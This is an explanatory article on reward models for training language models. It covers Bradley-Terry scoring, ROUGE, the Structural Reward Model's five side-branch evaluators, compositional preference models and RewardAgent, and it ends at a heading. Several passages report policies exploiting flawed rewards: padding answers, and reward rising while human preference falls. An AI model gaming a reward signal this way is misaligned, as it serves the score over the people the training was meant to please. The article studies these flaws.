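# Hand-designed evaluator modules in reward models, their benefits and costs

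## How reward models score answers and where separate evaluators enter

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Developers use this score in place of human judgement when they train a language model, because people can't grade every answer the model produces during training. The model being trained is called the policy, and training pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even when the score is wrong. For example, if the reward model scores long answers too highly, the policy will learn to write needlessly long answers.

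Most reward models are single networks trained on human choices. Some engineers prefer to build separate evaluators by hand, such as one for factual accuracy and another for style, and use their output in the reward. Two other groups also want answers judged on several criteria, but one would have a single network learn the criteria from data, and the other would have language models write the evaluators.

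### From human choices to a number

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked paid labellers which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. They trained a reward model to predict the labellers' choices, then used reinforcement learning to adjust a policy so that the reward model scored its summaries highly.

The step from choices to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

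P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.0) is about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum gives A a 73% chance of winning. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the labeller's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the labeller chose A and about 1.31 if the labeller chose B, in which case the update raises B's score relative to A's.

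Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this way of training constrains only the differences between scores. A score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, so it is awkward to add to a number from another source. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

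In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. The penalty keeps the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model learned to judge.

Developers can use a reward model to select answers without updating the policy, which takes less compute than training it. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use reward models to filter training data.

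### Scalar and generative reward models

Stiennon and colleagues trained a scalar reward model, which outputs one number and no explanation. Developers usually build such a model by adding a single linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the language model's internal representation of the text into a score. *RLBFF*, a 2025 paper on reward modelling, reports that scoring with its own scalar models takes only as much compute as generating one token (a word or a piece of one).

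A generative reward model writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The first answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the second lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The trained model wrote that the second answer had more detail but gave three species when the user had asked for two, and it chose the first.

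Writing out the reasoning can improve a verdict as well as document it. When Mahan and colleagues used an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, it agreed with the preference labels in a held-out test set 52% of the time when it answered immediately, and 68% when it wrote out its reasoning and took a majority vote over 32 attempts. Training closed most of that gap. Scalar models and the better generative models all reached about 73 to 74% on data like their training data, and the generative models were clearly ahead only on unfamiliar data. Writing a paragraph for each verdict also takes far longer than producing a number.

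The word "generative" is used loosely. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also applies it to models that write no critique and take their score from the probability of the next token. Only models that write critiques give readers an assessment to inspect. In *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) calls these critiques more expressive and more interpretable than bare scores.

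### ROUGE and the turn to learned rewards

Before researchers used learned reward models for summarisation, they trained summarisers by reinforcement learning on metrics defined by hand-designed formulas. The standard metric was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. BLEU was its counterpart for translation.

ROUGE worked fairly well for comparing whole systems, where its errors average out over many summaries. Using it as a reward is harder because it must distinguish good summaries from bad ones individually. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) checked ROUGE against human ratings of 2,500 individual summaries and found that it could hardly identify the ones people liked. ROUGE also needs a reference summary, and most large summarisation datasets offer only one per document, so a good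 summary in different words scores lower. A reward function that they learned from the human ratings tracked those ratings significantly better, without using a reference.

Stiennon and colleagues then compared the two kinds of reward. They first measured how often each agreed with labellers about which of two summaries was better. On summaries from models trained without human feedback, ROUGE agreed about 57% of the time. On the better summaries from their improved policy, ROUGE did no better than chance, at about 50%, while the learned reward models still agreed 62% of the time.

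In their second test, they drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from one model, kept the one a given metric scored highest, and asked people to judge the selected summaries. With ROUGE as the selector, quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than with any of the learned reward models. One likely reason is that shuffling a summary's sentences barely changes the word overlap that ROUGE measures, whereas it did change the learned models' scores. More than 90% of the time, the learned models also scored the original summary higher than a version with the participants' roles swapped.

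This is strong evidence against using one hand-written formula as the whole reward. It is much weaker evidence against a hand-designed evaluator with a narrower task, such as checking dates, whose output is only one part of the score. The learned reward also had flaws. When Stiennon and colleagues loosened the penalty on drift and optimised hard against an earlier version of their reward model, labellers' opinion of the summaries first rose and then fell, until higher reward went with lower human preference. This overoptimisation also happened with ROUGE. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

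Faults like these are a reason to add separate evaluators. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A correct answer about Schrödinger's cat said that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer differed only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A scalar reward model gave them 4.48 and 4.47. A third answer, which kept the error and added a clause of padding, scored 4.66. A module that only checked facts would have had to detect one wrong word.

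### Where a module's output can join the reward

A dimension is one named aspect of an answer that gets its own judgement. For example, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries on three dimensions (coverage, accuracy and coherence) as well as on overall quality. An evaluator module is a separate model, prompt or program that judges one dimension. It can be as large as a fine-tuned language model or as small as a script that checks an answer's length against a word limit.

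The module's output can enter at three places:

- **The input text.** The module writes an analysis and the developer appends it to what the reward model reads, as Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) do in *Structural Reward Model*; this is text fusion.
- **The sum of scores.** The module produces a number, and the final reward is a weighted sum of such numbers, as in the system of Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*; this is score fusion.
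- **The internal vectors.** The signal enters among the lists of numbers that the network computes between reading the text and giving the score.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that takes its signals from the network's own internal vectors rather than from an outside module. A small network called a sparse autoencoder re-expresses those vectors as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own adjustable weight in the score.

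The point where a module's output joins the scoring process determines who controls its influence. In a weighted sum, developers choose or fit the weights and can inspect them later. In text fusion, a module's analysis has no explicit weight, and its influence depends on how the reward model learned to use it.

### Three things "interpretable" can mean

Advocates of evaluator modules often call them interpretable, and the word covers claims of very different strength.

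The weakest test is whether a person can read the module's output. A fact-checking module that writes "the experiment concerns superposition, not entanglement" passes this test even if the reward model ignores the sentence and still prefers the longer answer.

A stronger claim is that the score splits exactly into named parts. For example, a reward might be 0.7 times an accuracy score plus 0.3 times a style score. An answer that scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1.0 for style then receives 0.65, of which 0.35 comes from accuracy and 0.30 from style.

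The strongest claim is that the named parts caused the score, for example that accuracy itself raised it rather than something correlated with accuracy. An exact split of the score does not guarantee this. If the module labelled "accuracy" actually responds to confident tone, the explanation is false even though the parts still add up to the score. Testing the claim requires an intervention, such as changing a fact while holding length and tone fixed, or removing the module and measuring how the score changes. An explanation that passes such tests is faithful.

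In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language-model judges to compare pairs of answers, once overall and once on each of 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. For each judge, they fitted weights that predict its overall choice from its attribute verdicts. The weights predicted about 82% of overall choices and came out nearly the same when refitted on different halves of the data. Yet Cao and colleagues write that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, "not its internal computation". A judge's choices can fit a heavy weight on correctness even if the judge never used its correctness verdict to make them. In a second experiment, they discarded the judges' overall choices and picked each winner by a weighted sum of the attribute verdicts, using newly fitted weights. Each attribute's contribution to that decision is known exactly, but the experiment doesn't show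 what drove the attribute verdicts themselves.

### The benchmarks

Claims that one reward model is better than another rely mostly on a few public test sets. Each set consists of paired answers, one better than the other, and a model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%.

RewardBench, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, is the broad one and covers chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger example, tests whether a model notices small errors of content and resists attractive style. In its hard setting the wrong answer is the longer or better formatted of the two. JudgeBench, from Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with one objectively correct answer in each.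 Judges that compare two answers directly see every pair in both orders and must give consistent verdicts, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. IFBench, which Peng and colleagues built, has 444 pairs and tests whether a model prefers the answer that obeys every constraint in the instruction. It is hardest when the other answer breaks only one. (An unrelated benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues has the same name.)

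The low scores in the original papers are out of date. On RM-Bench, a leading model of 2024 averaged 70.1% but fell to 46.6%, below chance, when style favoured the wrong answer. A year later, *Think Twice* (2025) reported an average of 85.9% for a model that reasons in two passes, and 92.1% on RewardBench. Cao and colleagues have since come close to perfect agreement with the labels on their RM-Bench pairs, for several judges, just by refitting attribute weights. They link this to clear style differences in the pairs that make the right answer easy to predict, which is a concern for a benchmark meant to test resistance to style. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) responded to rising scores with *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench in which most items offer one right answer among four and models score about 20 points lower.

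Researchers disagree about how well these numbers predict the quality of a trained policy. RM-Bench reports a strong correlation. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark tracked best-of-N results well, but that in reinforcement learning a high-scoring reward model could still do badly if it came from a different model family than the policy.

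## The case for hand-designed evaluators that write analyses

A benchmark can show that a reward model picks the wrong answer in three pairs out of ten without showing why. Teams that run search engines and recommendation systems need to know why so they can fix the product. Liu and colleagues designed the Structural Reward Model for such teams and presented it in November 2025 in the industry track of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. In their design, five other language models, called side branches, each write an analysis of one aspect of the answer. The reward model then reads these analyses together with the prompt and the answer, and still outputs a single number.

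### What a search team needs from a score

Suppose a shopper searches for waterproof sports earphones and the system recommends a pair that isn't waterproof. A low score shows the team only that the recommendation was bad. The system may have misread the query, lacked data about the earphones, or had the data and misstated it, and each fault needs a different repair. Liu and colleagues argue that a scalar reward model can't show which fault occurred. The model also receives only the prompt and the answer, and can't look anything up. *Open Rubric System* (2026) similarly argues that reducing preferences to one number can hide which criterion drove a judgement, which makes debugging difficult.

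Later work on commercial search supports the point about diagnosis. *LARF* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for Tencent's Yuanbao search that grades each result from 0 to 5, both overall and on semantic relevance, source authority, content quality and timeliness. The model grades each criterion separately because an overall label gives little feedback about which one a result violates. *SEEK* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluator built for the short-video platform Kuaishou that labels a whole page of results good, fair or bad and names the dimensions at fault. In the paper's example, a user searches for "Nutritious Breakfast". Most of the videos fit, but several drift into rapid weight loss and make poorly supported health claims, so the page has both a relevance fault and a content fault.

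A generative reward model could write all this down. Liu and colleagues object that such a model is slow, because it produces reasoning one token at a time, and that it is an uncontrolled "black box". The speed objection is sound for live search. Tang and colleagues measured 5.68 seconds per query-document pair when their model wrote out its reasoning, and 0.97 seconds when it only assigned grades.

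Generative reward models give a team little control over what their critiques cover, though "black box" is too strong a term because anyone can read the critiques. According to *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), these models typically write their critiques as free-form text. One critique may discuss tone and the next may not mention it, so a team can't count tone faults across ten thousand answers.

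None of this requires separate evaluators. *Beyond Length Scaling* has a language model sort the free-form rationale into named principles, each with its own judgement and verdict. Tang and colleagues use a single network with one output for each dimension. The case for separate modules depends on a further claim, also made by Liu and colleagues, that a team can find the failing dimension and then improve the component responsible for it.

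### The forerunner with a single critique

Earlier work had already appended written analysis to a reward model's input. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) prompted a language model to write a single critique of each answer, covering instruction following, truthfulness and helpfulness. They appended the critique to the answer and trained a scalar reward model on about 5,000 human comparisons. The same language model also critiqued the answers used to test the reward model.

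The benefit depended heavily on which model wrote the critiques. A reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 54.5% on RewardBench's reasoning questions without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, and 43.1% with critiques from the small Llama 2 chat model. The benefit also depended on the starting model. Ye and colleagues built another reward model on Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model that had already gone through instruction and preference training. It scored 90.3% on the same questions without critiques, and critiques from each of the six models that wrote them lowered its score.

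Liu and colleagues fault this line of work for not filtering the critiques for correctness, and their own design adds a filter. It also replaces the all-purpose critique with five narrower ones and trains a separate evaluator to write each.

### From bad cases to five defects

The design process starts with what Liu and colleagues call "bad cases", where the reward model's evaluation differs from what people expected. They find these cases by cross-validation, splitting the training data into several parts, training a reward model on all but one, testing it on the part left out, and repeating this until each part has been left out once. Every example then gets a score from a model that never saw it in training, so the errors are ones the model would also make on new data.

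In the next step, attribution, the team works out why each case failed and groups the causes into recurring patterns. Liu and colleagues also used manual quality checks and user complaints in this step. They settled on five patterns and built one side branch for each.

| Defect | Share | Example | Side branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic mismatch | 38.7% | "Portable charger" and "power bank" fail to match | Semantic |
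| Missing entity knowledge | 22.1% | Properties of graphene fabric are absent | Entity |
| Factual inconsistency | 15.4% | Overstated battery life | Fact-checking |
| Redundancy | 13.2% | Similar recommendations repeated | Quality |
| Wrong tone | 9.8% | Technical specifications in casual language | Style |

People designed the list of dimensions by hand, but each side branch learns its judgement from example texts. Nobody wrote a rule for what counts as a wrong tone, whereas ROUGE measures word overlap with a hand-written rule.

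The shares add up to 99.2%, and Liu and colleagues don't give the number of cases behind them. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance here. Factual errors come third in the table, but Liu and colleagues report that most of the "critical" bad cases involved them. They highlight medical questions, news and professional advice as areas where factual errors can do serious harm.

More awkwardly, the list doesn't match the need that motivated it. In their introduction, Liu and colleagues name relevance, timeliness and authority as the dimensions on which search teams judge results. Of these, only relevance has a side branch, though Tang and colleagues grade timeliness and authority separately. Another branch's text can still mention an outdated source, as the semantic branch's analysis does in one of Liu and colleagues' worked examples. But a team that wanted to track timeliness would have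 to search the other branches' text for it.

Liu and colleagues also write that they noticed the recurring problems by studying public training and evaluation datasets. If those datasets included the benchmarks they later reported results on, they chose the five dimensions partly to suit those benchmarks.

### How a side branch learns to write

Each side branch is a copy of Llama3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues adapt it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

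The training data begins as prompts and answers. For a prompt p and an answer r, the developers sample M candidate analyses, a⁽¹⁾ to a⁽ᴹ⁾. A judge model J then reads the prompt, the answer and one candidate, and gives the candidate a quality score between 0 and 1:

q = J(p, r, a⁽ⁱ⁾)

The developers keep a candidate only if its score reaches a threshold τ:

D = {(p, r, a⁽ⁱ⁾) : J(p, r, a⁽ⁱ⁾) ≥ τ}

If four candidates scored 0.91, 0.84, 0.62 and 0.35 and the threshold were 0.8, the first two would enter the training set D. Liu and colleagues call this best-of-N sampling, although best-of-N normally keeps only the highest scorer. They don't give the threshold, the number of candidates, the dataset sizes or the name of the model that wrote the candidates. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out the model's name is a serious omission, because whether critiques helped at all depended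 on which model wrote them.

The side branch then learns to reproduce the surviving texts. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L(φ) = −(1/|D|) × Σ log P_φ(a | p, r)

Here φ stands for the side branch's trainable weights, |D| is the number of examples, and the sum runs over all of them. P_φ(a | p, r) is the probability that the side branch would write analysis a after reading the prompt and the answer. A language model computes this probability by multiplying the probabilities it gives each token in turn. If an analysis had three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability would be 0.36 and the penalty would be about 1.02. Raising the three probabilities to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 would cut the penalty to about 0.57.

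This loss rewards imitating texts that the judge favored. It has no term for whether an analysis is true or helps the reward model agree with people, so both depend on the judge.

### How the reward model uses the five texts

Once the side branches can write, the developers run them on human preference data. Each item has a prompt p, the answer r_c that people chose and the answer r_j that they rejected. The five side branches write five texts about each answer, and the developers join everything end to end:

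x_c = p ⊕ r_c ⊕ t_c⁽¹⁾ ⊕ t_c⁽²⁾ ⊕ … ⊕ t_c⁽⁵⁾

x_j = p ⊕ r_j ⊕ t_j⁽¹⁾ ⊕ t_j⁽²⁾ ⊕ … ⊕ t_j⁽⁵⁾

The symbol ⊕ means "followed by", and t_c⁽¹⁾ is the first side branch's text about the chosen answer. The reward model scores the two long inputs and learns from the scores by the ordinary Bradley-Terry procedure.

Only the reward model's own weights change at this stage. If the fact-checking branch often approves false statements, training on the preference data can't correct it. At most, the reward model can learn to give that branch's text less influence. Each side branch also receives only one answer at a time, so the style branch can't write that one answer is more formal than the other. Any comparison has to come from the difference between the two scores.

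This arrangement complicates repairing one component at a time. Retraining the style branch changes the text that the reward model takes as input, but the reward model was trained on the old text. Liu and colleagues don't discuss whether the reward model then needs retraining. Huang and colleagues, who keep their criteria as written guidance outside the model, faced a similar problem. They revise the guidance for one criterion without changing the model's weights, then test the revision on new cases and a fixed set of old ones before deploying it. A Structural Reward Model would need a similar check.

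### What each side branch reads and writes

According to the training formula, every side branch takes the prompt and one answer as input, and the branches differ in the text they are trained to write.

The **style branch** writes an analysis of how well the answer's tone and wording match the style of the prompt. Liu and colleagues justify it with complaints from customer service, where the wrong tone makes users uncomfortable or less trusting. But matching the prompt is only a rough measure of the right tone. The defect in their table is technical specifications in casual language, where the tone clashes with the answer's own content rather than with the prompt. Someone who asks in slang which charger won't ruin their phone may still want the voltage stated soberly. The branch could describe that sober answer as a mismatch, and the reward model would have to learn from human choices that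 such a mismatch does no harm.

The **entity branch** identifies the people, products, substances and other named things in the prompt and the answer, then writes background on them and their relationships. Liu and colleagues say it draws on external knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts in the form "thing, relation, thing". Its output can take a similar form, such as a triple that links coffee to a benefit and the benefit to lower cardiovascular risk. The researchers expect the branch to help most in fields with many specialist terms, such as finance, medicine and law.

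The entity branch supplies evidence but, unlike the style branch, doesn't judge the answer. If an answer about a graphene jacket leaves out how the fabric behaves, the branch can give the reward model the missing properties, but its output doesn't have to mention the omission. This may well improve the score, but it is less useful for diagnosis, because a person looking for the failing dimension still has to compare the background with the answer.

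The **quality branch** writes feedback on whether the answer is varied and creative, so that the reward model can mark down repetitive or unoriginal text. Its name is misleadingly broad because it doesn't judge overall quality. Variety and creativity are rather different properties, since an answer can avoid all repetition and still be dull. The branch can catch five near-identical products in one answer, but it reads one answer at a time, so it can't detect that a system gives every shopper the same list. Similarly, Huang and colleagues treat redundancy as a property of the whole results page because it can only be seen by comparing results.

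The **semantic branch** writes about the themes and intent of the prompt and answer. It targets the errors of reward models that match surface wording. Such models can miss that "portable charger" and "power bank" mean the same thing because the phrases share no words. They can also match ordinary sports earphones to a query for waterproof ones because the product description and the query share most of their words.

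The **fact-checking branch** compares the answer's factual statements with "known facts" and writes an analysis of their accuracy. Liu and colleagues never identify the source of those facts. If the source is what Llama3-8B learned in training, the branch will struggle to check claims about a battery that went on sale last week. *OpenReward* (2025) addresses this weakness by giving a reward model search tools, on the grounds that model weights can't reliably hold external, up-to-date information. The entity branch might retrieve the battery's specifications, but the fact-checking branch couldn't use them, because no branch receives another's text. The reward model would have to combine the two branches' outputs itself.

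### Conflicting descriptions of the system

The account so far follows the paper's main text. In the appendices, Liu and colleagues describe parts of what seems to be a different system.

The main text describes the semantic branch as a Llama3-8B model that writes prose, but the appendix describes it as a fine-tuned sentence-BERT, a much smaller kind of network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The branch embeds the prompt and the answer separately and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 0.96. This number takes little compute, but a reader can't learn from it which part of the query the answer missed, as they could from a written analysis. The number may go into the prompt of the model that writes the prose, but Liu and colleagues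 don't say so.

The entity branch has a similar problem. According to the appendix, it looks up each entity in a product knowledge graph, collects the entity's attributes and neighbours, and stays current because the graph takes in new listings every hour. But in the training formula, the branch's text depends only on the prompt and the answer. If the branch learned its background facts during fine-tuning, hourly updates to the graph would never reach it. If it retrieves them when it runs, the formula leaves out an input, and a team reproducing the system from the paper would have to design its own retrieval step.

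The judge's identity is also unclear. Liu and colleagues call it a "high-performance" Llama3-8B model, but they write it as o₁ in their formulas and link in a footnote to OpenAI's page for o1, a far stronger reasoning model from a different company. The difference matters because the judge determines what every side branch learns.

It also affects how independent the filter is. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students against one another. They measured how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates for that student. The excess averaged 24% to 28% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The bias was worst on subjective questions and criteria, which is a concern for judging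 style and creativity. The study covered the grading of finished models, so applying its result to the filtering of training texts is an extrapolation. Still, if Llama models both wrote and filtered the candidates, the filter may have favoured texts for sounding like Llama.

Another conflict concerns the order of computation. Liu and colleagues explain the system's speed by saying that all the side branches and the main reward model can run in parallel. The side branches can run in parallel with one another, but the reward model can't start scoring a complete input until they finish, because their texts are part of that input.

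Because of these conflicts, nobody could confidently rebuild the system from the paper or know which version produced its results. Each conflict may have an innocent explanation, such as an appendix that describes an earlier or commercial version, and none of them refutes the idea of evaluators that write analyses.

### Limitations that Liu and colleagues concede

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the side branches take significant domain knowledge to design, extensive tuning, and more computation than a scalar reward model. The design requires domain knowledge because someone has to examine failures, decide how many kinds there are (here, five), and collect good example texts for each kind. Those choices can also go out of date, and updating a fine-tuned side branch means training it again. Huang and colleagues point out that platform content, user intent and evaluation policy keep changing,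 and that a model with criteria built into its weights has to be retrained whenever policy changes.

They also concede that the system depends on high-quality training data and that their judge could introduce noise or bias. Language-model judges have many known biases, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for twelve of them, including preferences for length, an assertive manner and concrete detail. A judge that favors assertive writing would keep confident analyses and filter out hesitant ones. The side branches would then learn to write confidently, even about answers they had misjudged.

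Finally, they concede that text fusion, which appends every analysis to the prompt and answer, can make the input excessively long and increase the reward model's processing load, and they suggest that future work look for a more efficient way to combine the texts. The Structural Reward Model appends all five texts to every answer, including a style analysis when style is irrelevant. Huang and colleagues avoid some of this by training a small router to pick the relevant criteria from a bank of twelve for each page of results, partly because they worried that irrelevant criteria would interfere with the judgement.

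## The case for hand-designed evaluators whose scores are added together

An evaluator module can output a number instead of a written analysis. This keeps the reward model's input short and gives each dimension an explicit weight. But the number comes without reasons, so a team that sees a style score of 3 out of 10 can't tell from it which sentence was too casual.

### Thirteen questions and fourteen coefficients

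Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) present the plainest form of the approach in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. They argue that whether a text is preferable is hard for a language model to judge and for a person to check, so they replace that question with easier ones, such as whether the text is easy to read.

They chose by hand 13 features that they believed underlie human preferences. Eight are merits: helpfulness, specificity, understanding of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability and sufficient detail. Five are faults: bias, repetition, excessive length, ignoring the user's context and ignoring the user's individual preferences. They also included the answer's length, which a program can count.

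For each of the 13 features, a language model reads the conversation and a one-line description of the feature, then outputs only a number from 1 to 10. Each end of the scale has a label. For factuality, 1 means "egregiously incorrect" and 10 means "fully correct". A 10 is also the best score for faults such as repetition, so an answer that never repeats itself should get a 10. Adding a feature requires only writing a few short phrases and refitting the weights, whereas each side branch of the Structural Reward Model needs its own fine-tuning data.

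Raw scores for different features aren't comparable, because the model might give most answers an 8 for readability and a 4 for detail. Go and colleagues therefore standardise each feature by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If detail averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a raw 7 would become 1.5. The score of an answer A is a weighted sum of the standardised values:

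s(A) = λ₁z₁(A) + λ₂z₂(A) + … + λ₁₄z₁₄(A)

Here z₁(A) is the answer's standardised value on the first feature, and λ₁ is that feature's coefficient, or weight. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula rearranged. Unlike standard reward model training, logistic regression here adjusts only the 14 coefficients to fit human choices and leaves the language model that scores the features unchanged. A penalty shrinks the coefficients of features that add little. With so few numbers to fit, the method needs little data. Go and colleagues found that two models fitted to separate sets of comparisons agreed consistently once each set had more than about 500 comparisons.

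### One pair of answers worked through

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what they can create with Java programming. The first answer explains in one sentence that Java is a language for making computer applications. The second is the single word "Robots". Go and colleagues report GPT-3.5's scores for each answer on five features, so the sums below cover five of the 14 terms.

| Feature | Coefficient | First answer: value | First answer: contribution | "Robots": value | "Robots": contribution |
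|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.297 | 0.509 | 0.125 |
| Sufficient detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | 0.215 | −0.075 | −0.018 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.316 | −0.569 | −0.106 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.559 | 0.103 | 0.559 | 0.103 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 2.117 | 0.091 | −0.239 | −0.010 |
| Sum | | | 1.022 | | 0.094 |

The difference between the sums is 0.928, which gives the first answer a 72% chance of winning on these features alone. Factuality contributes the most to this difference (0.422, almost half), even though helpfulness has the largest coefficient. Readability has no effect here because both answers got the same value.

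But the factuality values are odd. People can program robots in Java, so "Robots" is a true answer, yet its factuality value is well below the average of zero. Another example answer in the paper wrongly attributes the Mona Lisa to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century, but its factuality value is above average, at 0.278. That answer is much longer and more detailed than "Robots", so GPT-3.5 may have been counting detail as factuality.

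The coefficients also depend on which language model scores the features. Go and colleagues fitted a second set using Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and describe the order of importance as generally consistent apart from a few features. Those few change a lot: helpfulness falls from first to ninth, attention to context rises from tenth to first, and readability falls from fourth to last, with a coefficient of −0.120. That negative coefficient presumably doesn't mean that people dislike readable answers. Most of the features are positively correlated, and a regression can shift weight between overlapping features without predicting choices much worse. A feature's coefficient is therefore a poor guide to how much people care about that feature.

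### How the selected answers fared

Go and colleagues tested the method by using each reward model for best-of-N selection among 16 answers from a small language model. Claude 2, in place of human judges, then chose the better of the selected answer and one drawn at random from the same 16. Go and colleagues picked Claude 2 because it had played no part in scoring the features. They ran the test on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP, a set of replies to questions that people posted online.

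| Reward model | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Compositional, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard, built on Flan-T5-XL | 0.588 | 0.564 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because both models use Flan-T5-XL and the same human choices. On HH-RLHF, the compositional model is clearly ahead, by about 15 points with standard errors of about 3. On SHP, the gap is under 2 points with standard errors of about 4, so the test shows no real difference. The top row's figures come from a single run and partly reflect GPT-3.5 being the stronger model.

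It is less clear that splitting the judgement into features produced the gain. When Go and colleagues used only the helpfulness score from Flan-T5-XL, the win rate on HH-RLHF was 0.707, so about three quarters of the advantage over the standard model came from a single broad question. Six features gave 0.754 and all 14 gave 0.742, a difference well within the noise. Go and colleagues suggest that the standard model had too little preference data, while a prompted model can draw on everything it learned in pretraining. A standard reward model that other developers had trained on more data reached 0.829, which fits this explanation.

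The choice of judge may also have helped the compositional models. The prompt for Claude 2 listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as the criteria, and each of these closely matches one of the 13 features. Human judges without such a list might have found a smaller gap.

### Modules that look things up and run code

GPT-3.5 scored the false Mona Lisa answer without looking anything up. Peng and colleagues give their modules tools for checking. Their system, RewardAgent, also keeps an ordinary reward model in the sum and adds modules for two things that they think such models judge badly: factual accuracy and explicit constraints in the instruction. For an instruction x and an answer y, the reward is

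r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

The first term is the score from the ordinary reward model, here the existing model ArmoRM, multiplied by its weight λ. In the second term, aᵢ is the score from module i and wᵢ is that module's weight. The sum includes only the modules that a router selects for the instruction.

The **router** is a language model that reads the instruction and a short description of each module, which Peng and colleagues wrote by hand. According to these descriptions, an instruction needs a factuality check if the answer may contain claims about the world, and a constraint check if the instruction sets extra requirements such as length, keywords or format. The router outputs the labels of the checks to run. Running only those checks saves computation and keeps irrelevant modules from adding their errors to the reward. But the router never reads the answer, so if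 it doesn't select a factuality check for a request for a poem, a false date in the poem will go unchecked.

The **factuality module** compares two answers on the key point where they disagree. A language model identifies that point, writes a search query about it, gathers evidence from Google or its own memory, and scores both answers against that evidence. Earlier methods break an answer into individual facts and search for evidence on each, which Peng and colleagues consider too expensive for a reward. In RM-Bench's Schrödinger example, the module would have only one word to check.

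The drawback of this saving is that the module doesn't check errors that both answers share. An answer's factuality score also depends on the answer it is compared with, though the formula treats the score as a property of that answer alone.

The **instruction module** turns constraints into programs. Suppose a user wants a summary of more than 300 words with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. A language model lists the three constraints and writes a short Python function for each that returns true or false. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. The module's score is the share of constraints that the answer meets, so meeting two of the three gives 0.67. Code can count words and commas, but it can't judge whether a tone is humorous, so the module leaves such requests to the ordinary reward model. People designed the module and its prompts, but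 a language model already does some of the design work by writing the individual checks.

Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1.0. Equal weights give equal influence only if the scores are on similar scales, and it's unclear whether they are. Factuality scores run from 0 to 1 in the main text but from 1 to 10 in the appendix's prompt, and Peng and colleagues describe no conversion. Suppose two answers score 8 and 5 for factuality. If Peng and colleagues add these scores unchanged, the gap of 3 outweighs any possible difference in the instruction score, which can't exceed 1. If they first divide by 10, the gap is 0.3, and one broken constraint out of three would outweigh it. Standardising the scores, as Go and colleagues do, would avoid this problem. Even so, RewardAgent beat ArmoRM on average across the benchmarks that Peng and colleagues used.

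### Fitting the weights to rules

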